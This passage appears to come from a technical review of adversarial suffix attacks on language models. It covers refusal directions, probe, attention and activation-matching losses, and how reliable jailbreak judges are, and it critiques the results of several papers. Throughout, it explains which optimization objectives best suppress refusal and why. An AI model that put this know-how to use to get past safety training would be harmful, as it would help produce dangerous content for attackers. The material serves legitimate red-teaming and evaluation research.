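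Whether $w$ points along $\hat r$ depends on how the two groups of activations are spread. If both are round clouds of equal size, the best linear classifier has weights parallel to the difference of their averages, which is the refusal direction. If the clouds are stretched, the weights can tilt away from it. Suppose the two numbers in the example have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8 within each topic. The best weights then point along (1, −0.8), and an activation of (0, 3) scores better than B, although the signed projection ranks it worse. Winninger and colleagues found $w$ close to $\hat r$ and $b$ close to zero in their models, and they conclude that the two methods are fundamentally similar.

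When summed over several layers, the probe loss and the signed projection can still rank suffixes differently, because the probe loss flattens out. Suppose suffix C gives readings of −6 and +1 at two layers, and suffix D gives −2 and −2. The signed projections sum to −5 for C and −4 for D, so C ranks better even though one of its layers still reads as harmful. The probe losses are 1.32 for C and 0.25 for D, so D ranks better. Pushing a reading from −5 to −6 barely lowers the probe loss, so the search gains more by working on the layer that still reads as harmful. This may partly explain why the probe version of Subspace Rerouting succeeded more often than the version with steering targets on three of four models. Winninger and colleagues call the gap odd and suspect a poor choice of loss.

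Both readings are biased by the requests used to define them. Winninger and colleagues drew their harmful requests mostly from hacking scenarios. They report that when a request concerned explosives, many suffixes led the model to mention explosives and then write a Python class with a name such as "Explosion". The probe loss had fallen and the model had not refused, but the output did not answer the request.

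A refusal direction can be computed without a set of requests. Winninger and colleagues describe a method from earlier work that uses the model's output layer, which holds one vector for each vocabulary token. Subtracting the vectors of typical compliant openings, such as "Sure", from those of typical refusal openings, such as "I", gives the direction. At the last layer, ignoring the final rescaling step, the projection of an activation on that direction is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". An internal objective that uses this projection is therefore equivalent to an output objective at the last layer, and differs from one only when the search measures the projection at earlier layers.

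### Attention losses

Attention consists of many small units called heads. At the last token of the prompt, a head gives every earlier token $j$ a positive weight $a_j$, and the weights sum to one. The head's output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where the value vector $v_j$ holds what the head copies from token $j$.

Arditi and colleagues looked for the heads in Qwen 1.8B that write most strongly along the refusal direction, and studied the top eight. These heads normally attend to the request. When the researchers appended their one adversarial suffix, the heads attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. Winninger and colleagues saw the same shift when they compared successful and unsuccessful suffixes, and built two losses on it:

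$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = -\sum_k \alpha_k \sum_{j \in \text{suffix}} a_j^{(k)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \Big\| \sum_j a_j^{(k)} v_j^{(k)} \Big\|.$$

Here $k$ runs over the chosen heads. The first formula is the simplest form of the hijack score, and rewards attention to the suffix. Optimizing the second shrinks each head's output. The attention weights sum to one, so no suffix can bring them all to zero. The search has to move the weight to tokens with small value vectors or shrink the vectors.

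Suppose a head gives weight 0.7 to the request, 0.2 to the template and 0.1 to the suffix, and their value vectors have components of 3, 0.5 and 0 along the refusal direction. The head then writes 2.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.2 along that direction. If a new suffix swaps the weights of request and suffix, the head writes only 0.4. But if the new suffix's value vectors have a component of 4, the head writes 3.2, and refusal becomes more likely even though the attention loss has improved. A loss on the head's output guards better against this, because it measures what the head writes.

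The output loss worked slightly better but needed more steps, and both did worse than probe losses on every model where the comparison was meaningful. Attention losses also take more preparation, because someone first has to find the heads that matter. Winninger and colleagues had to target the three or four highest-scoring heads together to get a reasonable success rate, although earlier work had found that disabling a single head sharply weakened refusal.

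### Which layer and which token

A probe can classify requests accurately at a layer that does not determine whether the model refuses. Winninger and colleagues found that probes were more than 95% accurate from the third layer on. They then used the probe loss to optimize a suffix of only three tokens on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and varied which layers the loss covered.

| Layers in the loss | Success | Probe readings along the way |
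|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | Harmless at layer 5, harmful again soon after |
| 5 and 14 | 54% | Successful runs stayed near 0.6 probability of harmless in between; failed runs went back to harmful |
| 5, 10 and 14 | 100% | Near 1.0 from layer 5 to the end |

When the loss targeted only layer 5, the search achieved the intended shift, but the model still refused every time. Later layers, which also receive information from the request through their own attention, undid the shift. Winninger and colleagues connect this result with a comparison of the refusal directions they computed at every layer. The directions differed in the early layers but were almost identical from about two thirds of the way through the model. They explain that an early shift comes before the model has formed a stable representation of harm, while a shift at layer 10 carries over to layer 14.

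The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their depth. There was no run with layer 14 alone, or with 10 and 14 but not 5, and Winninger and colleagues say they lacked the time to compare enough strategies. They also tested only one very small model. The experiment does show that a loss on one early layer can reach its minimum without changing the reply. Using a loss on layer 5 alone also saves computation, because the search can stop each forward pass a third of the way through the model.

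Cakar and colleagues varied the scope more widely on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Besides the single reading at layer 14, they averaged the squared projection over all tokens at that layer, over all layers at one token, and over everything:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{L\,|P|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{p \in P} \big(h_p^{(l)} \cdot \hat r\big)^2.$$

The widest loss scored highest under two judges, a count of missing refusal phrases and the safety classifier LlamaGuard, but it scored below the single reading under the HarmBench classifier. The formula is less global than it looks, for two reasons. A language model processes text from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request tokens before it, and the terms for those tokens don't affect how candidates rank. The formula also applies the direction from layer 14 to all layers. If the measurements on Llama 3.2 hold here too,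 that direction may have little to do with refusal in the early layers.

### Activations that no text produces

Ablation and steering (adding a vector to the activations while the model runs) can produce activations that no suffix can. There are finitely many suffixes of a given length, and each yields one activation per layer and token, so most points in activation space don't correspond to any text. Editing activations might therefore change the model's behavior through states that a prompt search can never reach.

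Winninger and colleagues compared adversarial suffixes with direct edits to the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. They ran 60 harmful requests unchanged, with random tokens added, with suffixes found by their search, and with edits at layers 5, 8, 10 and 14. The edits reversed the sign of the component along the refusal direction, but after each one the component drifted back toward refusal until the next edit lowered it again. With the suffixes, it stayed negative throughout the layers in between, including those the search had not targeted. The edited activations also formed a separate cluster at every depth. In the deeper layers, activations from the suffixes were about as close to the normal ones as activations from random tokens were.

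They interpret this as the model correcting an unnatural state. But some of the contrast comes from the design. The comparison used successful suffixes, so the search had already discarded text whose effect faded before the output. The suffix search also aimed for a stronger shift than the edits made. Measuring along one direction can't distinguish these explanations, but the separate clusters suggest that an edit is a poor guide to what text can achieve.

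### Searching for text that reproduces a steering vector

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tests the matter directly by asking whether some text has the same effect as an edit. The method, ActGCG, first runs the plain prompt $x$ and adds a steering vector $\alpha v_\ell$ at four middle and late layers, at the template tokens that precede the reply. The resulting activations $t_{\ell,p}$ become the target. Then GCG's token swaps look for a suffix $s$ that produces the same activations at the same tokens without any edit:

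$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \big\| h_{\ell,p}(x \oplus s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\|^2.$$

The template tokens are the same for every prompt, so they are a convenient place to compare activations. Unlike a projection, this loss depends on every number in the activation. If the target in the earlier example is (−1, 1), B has a loss of 0 and (−1, 40) has a loss of 1,521, although their projections are the same.

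Akar tried two steering vectors. The first, which makes a model reply in German, is the average difference between the activations for German questions with German answers and those for the same material in English. The second is the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Each search optimized a 20-token suffix for 250 steps.

Suffixes optimized for the German vector, one for each of 30 English prompts, produced German replies to 87% of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, 97% on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 100% on Llama-3.2-3B. Adding the vector directly to Gemma gave 90%, only slightly more than the suffixes. GCG with a German opening as its target string reached 37% on Gemma and 83% on Qwen3-1.7B, but Akar tried only one such opening and notes that others might do better. Akar also averaged the shifts that the 30 suffixes caused in Gemma's activations into one vector. Adding this averaged vector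 to Gemma without any suffix produced German 80% of the time.

The reversed refusal direction gave weaker results on 22 harmful requests, one from each of 22 categories:

| Model | Method | Judged harmful by the HarmBench classifier | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Steering vector added directly | 50% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ActGCG | 27% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GCG with target string | 14% | 36% |
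| Qwen3-1.7B | ActGCG | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GCG with target string | 50% | 100% |

According to the classifier, ActGCG succeeded on six requests and GCG on three with Gemma, while with Qwen ActGCG succeeded on nine and GCG on eleven. Differences of two or three requests are too small to show which method is better, and GCG was optimizing for a fixed affirmative opening, which is a weak target.

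Much of the shortfall comes from the steering vector itself, which got harmful answers to only half of the requests (first row), so a suffix that matched the target perfectly would probably have done no better. Akar edits four layers at a few template tokens, a much lighter intervention than that of Arditi and colleagues, whose ablation covers every layer and token, including those of the reply. ActGCG also fell well short of the steering vector on refusal but not on German, although the loss curves of the two tasks look much alike. Akar concludes that a suffix can match the target activations closely and still fail to produce the behavior.

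One plausible reason for the contrast is that an ordinary sentence, such as "Please answer in German", already produces the German behavior, so the search only has to find some text with the same effect. Safety training is meant to prevent any sentence from suppressing refusal.

Akar also replaced the 20 tokens with 20 freely adjustable vectors, so the search was no longer limited to the vocabulary. At a lower steering strength, these soft suffixes raised the German rate on Gemma from 53% to 97%. Both searches used the same loss, so the gap comes from limits on what real tokens can express or on GCG's ability to find the right ones. When Akar rounded each vector to the nearest real token, no reply was in German.

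### One direction or several

All the projection losses rest on the claim that one direction controls refusal, and later work disputes it from several sides.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, find directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They begin with a random vector and adjust it until ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions disabled refusal about as well as the difference of means and did about 40% less damage on TruthfulQA. They then searched for whole sets of directions of the form

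$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}, \qquad b_1, \dots, b_N \text{ at right angles to each other,}$$

in which every member controls refusal. With two vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the set, which they call a cone, would contain every direction in the upper right quarter of the plane. They found such cones with several dimensions. They also found that right angles don't make two directions independent, because later layers mix them and ablating one can change the effect of the other. Even under a stricter test of independence, more than one direction remained.

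In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model refuses in the same way for different reasons by computing separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 50 to 65 degrees. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and mainly the style of the refusal differed. Ablating the safety direction, however, nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories.

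Both sides are partly right. One direction is enough to make a model refuse, and in many models ablating one direction is enough to stop most safety refusals. A suffix has the harder task of lowering refusal through text, so the evidence on removal counts for more there. In the two-number example, suppose that (0, 1) also controls refusal. B, at (−1, 1), has the best signed projection on (1, 0), but it still has a reading of 1 on the second direction, and the model may refuse because of it. A loss that adds up the positive readings on both directions gives A 1.5, B 1, and a third candidate at (0.2, 0.2) only 0.4. The search would then keep the third candidate, which the signed projection ranks behind B. Akar's matching loss avoids the choice of directions, but it still depends on a steering vector built from a single difference of averages.

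Readings at different tokens may also measure different things. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reviews work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted a harmfulness direction at the request's own tokens and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. The two were separable in their experiments, and a jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This fits Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that suffixes leave the harmfulness reading largely unchanged. A search for prompts that get the actual request answered should then use the reading at the template tokens and leave harmfulness alone, since lowering the harmfulness reading may change the request's meaning.

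Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation of why one direction so often suffices. When a developer trains a model on a refusal that begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss on that first token, taken at the last layer's activation, is

$$g = -w_r + W p,$$

where $w_r$ is the output layer's vector for token $r$, and $Wp$ averages the vectors of all tokens by their predicted probabilities. If nearly every training refusal starts with the same word, nearly every example pushes the activations toward the same $w_r$. Labunets measures how spread out the first words are by a quantity called stable rank, which here equals one divided by the frequency of the most common first word. It is about 1.1 if 90% of refusals start with "I", and 10 if ten openings are equally common. In tests on one model with a billion parameters, OLMo-2, more varied openings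 went with activations that were less concentrated, and removing a single direction then weakened refusal less.

If this holds for larger models, the refusal direction is partly a by-product of repetitive training data, and a developer can change it. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go further and train a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction. They measure the overlap by

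$$d = \frac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance}_{\text{harmful}} + \text{variance}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

of the readings, and lower it while holding the model to its old refusals and its old answers. In the cheese example the means are 2 and −2 and both variances are 1, so $d = 8$. If training moved the means to 0.2 and −0.2, $d$ would be 0.08. The model would still decline questions about cheese, but a search that lowered the reading from 0.2 to −0.2 would have achieved nothing. Brugere and colleagues tested this defense on eight models against edits to the weights and against prefilled replies, and not against prompt search. A difference-of-means loss would probably suffer all the same, since it needs the separation that their training removes. GCG's target-string loss does not use that separation directly.

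## Measure success by harmful answers, not by missing refusals

The choice of judge can change which objective looks better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the criterion a tester cares about from the judge used to assess it. They add that a criterion can be precise but terrible, such as whether a reply contains the word "hibiscus". The absence of a refusal phrase is a more sensible criterion, but a reply can lack a refusal phrase and still not give the attacker an answer.

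Every judge makes mistakes. Let $a$ be the true share of harmful replies, $t$ the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured attack success rate is

$$m = t\,a + f\,(1-a) = f + (t-f)\,a.$$

Suppose attack A actually gets harmful answers on 20% of requests and attack B on 30%, and the judge flags every harmful reply and half of the harmless ones. The measured rates are 60% and 65%, so the order is right but the gap is half its true size. Now suppose the judge wrongly flags half of A's harmless replies but only 30% of B's. A still scores 60% but B scores 51%, so the worse attack ranks higher. A tester can't assume that the false-positive rate $f$ is the same for both attacks, because attacks with different objectives can fail in different ways.

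### Refusal phrases

Suppose someone asks the earlier model, which declines questions about cheese, how to make ricotta. Five different suffixes lead to five invented replies. The judge is a list of stock refusal phrases that includes "I'm sorry".

| Reply | Verdict from the list | Does it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss cheese." | Failure | No |
| "Thou shalt learn no dairy craft from me." | Success | No |
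| "Sure, here is how to make ricotta." (The reply ends there.) | Success | No |
| "Sure. Plant the ricotta in spring and water it weekly." | Success | No |
| "I'm sorry your last batch failed. Heat milk to 85 °C, add lemon juice and drain the curds." | Failure | Yes |

The verdict is right only for the first reply. Refusals like the archaic one have occurred in real tests. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), a search that made a fixed list of refusal messages unlikely led Llama-2 models to refuse in Shakespearean English, as in "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me". The loss of Zhou and colleagues also suppresses listed refusals, so a tester who scored its results with a similar list would be measuring what the search had optimized.

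Zhu and colleagues found replies like the next two among their hand-labelled GCG results. Some introduced an answer but stopped before giving it, and one responded to a dangerous request with gardening advice.

Tan and colleagues could not use the phrase list on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers, because it rarely writes the usual refusal markers. GPT-4o judged 4% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies harmful. Tan and colleagues also added random exploration to GCG on Llama-3.2-1B. The success rate measured by the phrase list rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, about one standard deviation, but the rate judged by GPT-4o stayed near 40%. A paper that reported only the phrase list could have presented this as a small improvement.

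### Classifiers and chat models as judges

A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as harmful or not. The HarmBench classifier, a retrained Llama 2 13B, takes a description of a harmful behavior and a reply, and classifies whether the reply is an instance of that behavior. Meta's LlamaGuard checks more broadly whether the text is unsafe. The two can disagree because a reply can contain unsafe remarks without doing what the request asked for.

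A tester can also prompt a general chat model to act as judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds of judge with human majority votes on 596 replies. The dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. For the three chat models, 81% to 94% of the flagged replies were harmful, but the models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If 40 of 100 replies were harmful, the classifier would flag about 47 replies, while the chat models would find between 2 and 26 of the 40.

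The classifier's overcounting matters more when an attack rarely works. In the example, it wrongly flags about 8 of 60 harmless replies, or 13%. At the same error rate, an attack that produced 4 harmful replies in 100 would score about 16%, and three quarters of the replies counted as successes would be harmless.

This problem is worse with newer models. Zhu and colleagues checked Gemma-2's replies by hand and found a true success rate of about 10%, while existing judges put it at up to nearly 40%. The judges' errors came from incomplete and off-target replies, which newer models often give instead of refusing. The judges never counted a direct refusal as a success. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers built these judges mostly on older models' replies.

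### Graded judges

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that scores how useful a reply is. A language model first decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

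The real ricotta recipe might get 4 for specificity and 5 for conviction, which rescale to 0.75 and 1 and average to 0.875. The reply that stops after its first sentence would get 1 and 1, and so score 0. The gardening reply is specific but ridiculous, so it might get 4 and 1, for a score of 0.375. Whether that counts as a success depends on the cutoff, which differs between papers. The judge can also score this sort of reply too high. The smaller, retrained version of StrongREJECT gave the real gardening reply 0.93.

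Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of attack and treated the median rating as correct. They then measured how much higher each automated judge scored the replies than people did, on average, and whether it ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same order as people did.

| Judge | Average excess over human score | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
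| List of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring instructions for a large model | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small retrained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The most important number here is the phrase list's negative correlation with human rankings. A tester who used the list to choose between attacks would have done worse than by picking at random.

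Souly and colleagues' explanation is that the jailbreaks that best overcome a model's unwillingness to answer also tend to make its answers worse. They ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusals, so the attacks could change only the quality of its answers. The attacks that worked best at stopping other models from refusing lowered Dolphin's scores the most. The same attacks also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions. Many of the 37 attacks disguise the request, for example with an unusual encoding, so the effect may be smaller for a 20-token suffix. Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases would miss the effect whatever its size.

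*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same human-labelled replies. On a set of 400 that included refusals, JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3%, StrongREJECT's instructions on 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its developers built that set, but JADES also had the highest agreement on another team's set of 330 replies, none of them refusals.

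Agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of those 330 replies were successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people on 78% of them. The judge from JailbreakBench, another common test suite, agreed on 85.5%, but more than a third of the replies it labeled successes were failures.

### Human checks

Human labellers also disagree with one another. Three annotators labelled each of the 400 replies in Mu's comparison as failed, partial or successful, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Studies also define success differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, told labellers to rate whether the model intended to comply, even if its instructions would not work, while Souly and colleagues asked them to rate usefulness. Dangerous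 advice with a fatal mistake could therefore count as a success in the first study and nearly a failure in the second. Cost also limits human labelling. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget, or about $1.80 per reply.

The audit found the HarmBench classifier right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests, and on up to 58% of a larger Gemma model's. A coin would get 50%, since half of the replies in the test were harmful. This looks hard to square with the 88% in Mu's comparison, but the audit's human labelers saw only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the cases most likely to fool one. By its counts, people found only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but the counts fit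 its remark that higher harm ratings were rarer.)

The audit also shows that a search can unintentionally exploit a judge's errors. Best-of-N, an attack that samples up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. With that many tries, the judge will eventually score a harmless reply as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but its rate was the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful).

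Multiplying by precision corrects for false alarms but not for misses. The full correction is $a = m \times \text{precision} / \text{recall}$, where recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. With Gao's figures for the classifier, 47 flagged replies in 100 become $47 \times 0.835 / 0.974 \approx 40$, the true number in the example above. To estimate recall, people have to label some replies that the judge did not flag, and they have to do this separately for each attack because error rates vary between attacks.

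### Activation-Guided GCG under three judges

Cakar and colleagues' tests of internal objectives show how the choice of judge can affect the results. The table below uses short names for the five losses of their method, Activation-Guided GCG. Single is the squared projection at one layer and token, and Negative is the signed projection there. Layer averages the squared projection over all tokens, Token averages it over all layers, and All averages it over both.

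They optimized one universal suffix per method on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 200 steps, kept the version with the lowest loss, and tested it on held-out requests. For comparison, they also ran these requests without a suffix, both on the original model and with the refusal direction ablated.

| Method | No refusal phrase | LlamaGuard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
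| GCG with target string | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | **4%** |
| All | **91%** | **9%** | 1% |
| Ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

All beats GCG by 15 points and comes within 7 points of ablation when success means the absence of refusal phrases. Its lead over GCG shrinks to one point, and it trails ablation by 61, when success is measured with the HarmBench classifier. Plain requests with no attack have a 39% success rate by the refusal-phrase measure.

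If the HarmBench classifier is roughly right, almost none of the replies to prompts with suffixes were harmful. With $a$ near zero, the formula above gives $m \approx f$, so the first column mostly measures how often the phrase list is wrong. That error rate rose from 39% without a suffix to 76% with GCG and 91% with All. A search that pushes down the refusal direction is likely to change how the model declines, and scoring by refusal phrases will register that change as progress.

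The ablation row shows that Llama-2 can write harmful answers to these requests and that the classifier flags them when it does. So All stopped the model from using the usual refusal phrases without getting it to answer. The output objective has the same weakness, since it can make a model write "Sure, here is" and then nothing useful. Winninger had already found that a prompt can evade the refusal subspace and still fail as an attack (*Exploring the use of mechanistic interpretability to craft adversarial attacks*, a student project from a 2024 course). The off-topic replies under Subspace Rerouting are a related failure.

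The scores alone can't show what the replies contained. The model may have refused in other words, or the suffix may have garbled the request, and only reading the replies would settle it. In an earlier paper, *Improving GCG*, the same team (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025) measured the distance between the activations under each suffix and those under ablation. Every suffix left the model farther from the ablated state than no suffix did. They concluded that ablation is a very small change and that the searches cause much larger ones, which fits the idea that the suffixes disturb a lot besides refusal. These measurements need some caution, because several cosine similarities in the same table exceed 1, which is impossible.

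GCG's 0% doesn't help the case for internal objectives either. GCG reached 34.5% on this model in Arditi and colleagues' test, which gave each request its own suffix. Here it had only 200 steps to find one suffix for all requests. An internal objective's 4% is weak evidence against such a baseline. On a test set of 100 requests, the difference would be four answers against none, which could easily be chance.

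### Two abstracts with opposite conclusions

The ranking of the internal losses also depends on the judge, with All ahead under two judges and Single ahead under the HarmBench classifier. With 100 requests, the 95% interval would be about 1% to 10% for Single and near 0% to 5% for All, so the classifier's ranking is weak evidence too.

The ranking also reversed between versions of the work. The abstract of *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that suppressing refusal at a single layer and token works better than suppressing it globally, and presents this as a sign that safety representations are "causally localized". The abstract that Cakar and colleagues published in June 2026 reports that global suppression works better and that the representations are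 "distributed across the forward pass". The July 2026 version reaches the same conclusion as the June one. Otherwise the abstracts match almost word for word.

The 2025 paper has a table that fits the ICLR abstract:

| Method | No refusal phrase, 2025 | No refusal phrase, 2026 | HarmBench, 2025 | HarmBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76% | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| Single | 82% | 84% | 6% | 4% |
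| All | 75% | 91% | 0% | 1% |
| Ablation | 98% | 98% | 56% | 62% |

The reversal comes almost entirely from All, which gained 16 points under the phrase list and one under the classifier, while Single barely moved. The team has not published a reason for the change, but two differences in method might account for it. In 2025 they trained the internal suffixes on harmful requests from Arditi and colleagues and only GCG on AdvBench, whereas in 2026 they trained both on AdvBench. The 2025 formula for All also used each layer's own refusal direction, while the 2026 formula uses one direction for every layer. The change could also be due to chance, because each method has only one suffix and another run of the search might have found a better or worse one.

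Single scores highest under the classifier in both tables, so the evidence on harmful answers never favored global suppression. The conclusion that refusal is distributed through the model rests on the phrase list and on LlamaGuard's 9% against 6%. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that a loss over many layers and tokens might do better simply because it gives the search a richer gradient.

Ablation uses no suffix and no search, so its HarmBench score can't have risen from 56% to 62% because of the new training requests or luck in the search. The direction, the judge's setup or the sampling of replies must have changed. The six-point rise equals the largest gap between any two suffixes under that classifier in either table.

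## Read the studies that report gains from internal objectives

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 report that internal signals improve searches built on GCG. Two of them keep the target string and use activations or attention to help the search reach it. The other two drop the target string, so they test an internal objective more directly, but one of them also changes many other parts of the search. All four compare their attacks with a version of GCG that targets an opening like "Sure, here is", the weak target from 2023.

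### Activations that shape the shortlist

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, report that attack success rate rose from 38% to 68% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and that 87% of their suffixes made the model write the target string exactly. Their attack has two parts, and both change only the gradient that GCG uses to shortlist tokens. The target-string loss is still used to select among the candidates, so the attack changes GCG's optimizer but keeps its objective.

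Each layer adds a term to the activation, so the gradient flows back by two routes, one through the existing activation and one through the added term. The first part, LSGM, halves the gradient from the added term and doesn't read the activations. Suppose the two routes give −1.0 and +0.6 for the token "river", and −0.5 and −0.1 for "lamp". The full gradients are −0.4 and −0.6, so GCG rates "lamp" higher. With the second route halved, they are −0.7 and −0.55, and "river" comes first. Li and colleagues found that the two routes pull in opposite directions in most of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and that the route through the existing activation has much more influence on the loss.

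The second part, LILA, uses activations from an intermediate layer. Let $h^{(0)}$ be the activation at one chosen token and layer when the search starts, and $h^{(t)}$ the activation there at step $t$. LILA replaces the gradient at that point with

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{h}\mathcal{L}\|}{\|v\|}\, v, \qquad v = h^{(t=0)} - h^{(t)}.$$

The vector $v$ points from the current activation back to the starting one, where the loss was higher, so it roughly estimates the direction in which the loss rises. The estimate is based on the whole run so far instead of a tiny step around the current suffix. The fraction in front scales $v$ to the same length as the gradient it replaces.

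Li and colleagues arrived at this version after a more direct one failed. They first optimized the projection of a whole layer's activations onto such a vector, but only 44% of the resulting suffixes produced the exact target, compared with 54% for GCG. They found that this projection's correlation with the loss was at most 0.5 at every layer, while the correlation for a projection onto the ordinary gradient exceeded 0.8 after layer 14. The failure is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because their vector came from a previous GCG run and not from harmful and harmless requests. Counting exact matches also favors GCG, which optimizes for them.

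The table gives the results on 100 AdvBench requests with a separate suffix for each. The HarmBench classifier judged success.

| Method | Exact target, Llama-2-7B | Success, Llama-2-7B | Success, Llama-2-13B | Success, Mistral-7B | Success, Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, standard 512 candidates per step | 60% | 44% | 40% | 92% | 61% |
| GCG, reduced candidates | 54% | 38% | 33% | 74% | 59% |
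| Reduced, with LSGM | 72% | 62% | 43% | 88% | 64% |
| Reduced, with LILA | 70% | 59% | 48% | 80% | 61% |
| Reduced, with both | 87% | 68% | 52% | 93% | 68% |

The headline gain of 30 points is relative to the reduced GCG, which tests only 20 candidates per step on the Llama and Mistral models and 160 on Phi-3. Compared with standard GCG, the combination gains 24 points on Llama-2-7B, 12 on Llama-2-13B, 7 on Phi-3 and 1 on Mistral. It is also much faster, taking about 3 minutes per suffix on Llama-2-7B compared with 85 minutes for standard GCG.

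LILA alone adds between 2 and 21 points to the reduced GCG, but only 4 to 9 points when added to LSGM. Each of those smaller gains could be noise in a 100-request test, though all four are positive. So intermediate activations probably help GCG find good token swaps, but more than half of the main reported gain can be achieved without them.

Llama-2-7B wrote the target string on 87% of the 100 requests, but the classifier found harmful answers on only 68%. It therefore found no harmful answer in at least 19 of the responses that contained the target string. Better shortlisting makes the search reach its target more often but doesn't fix flaws in the target itself.

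### An attention term beside the target string

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, add a second term to GCG's loss, so here an internal signal does help choose the suffix. While the model processes the target string, every target token gives some attention to every earlier token. Wang and colleagues take these weights from the last layer and average them over the suffix tokens and the target tokens to get a score $s_{\text{suffix}}$. The loss is

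$$\mathcal{L} = w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} - w_a\, s_{\text{suffix}},$$

with $w_t = 1$ and $w_a$ between 50 and 100 in the main tests. The weight has to be large because attention spread over many tokens is small. With $w_a = 100$, a rise in $s_{\text{suffix}}$ from 0.020 to 0.025 lowers the loss by 0.5, as much as making the target string 1.65 times as likely.

The reasoning behind the term is that attention to the suffix comes at the expense of attention to the request and the system message. Plain GCG already causes much of this shift. In one comparison, average attention to the request fell from 0.058 at the start to 0.046 after GCG and 0.042 with the extra term. A larger shift is not always better. AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves hand-written jailbreak prompts, lowered the figure to 0.012 but succeeded less often than either method. Wang and colleagues explain that a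 model that hardly attends to the request may write something irrelevant, and they keep the target string in the loss partly to prevent this.

The experiments covered seven open models and 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as judge and the same number of steps and candidates for both attacks. With the attention term, the average success rate rose from 64.3% to 70.6%. The largest gain was on Gemma-7B, from 63% to 75%, and the smallest was on Mistral-7B, from 94% to 95%. Llama-2-7B went from 48% to 58% and Llama-3-8B from 42% to 45%. With only 100 requests, most of these differences are too small to be convincing individually. But if the attention term made no difference, the chance of a higher success rate on all seven models would be only about 1 in 128.

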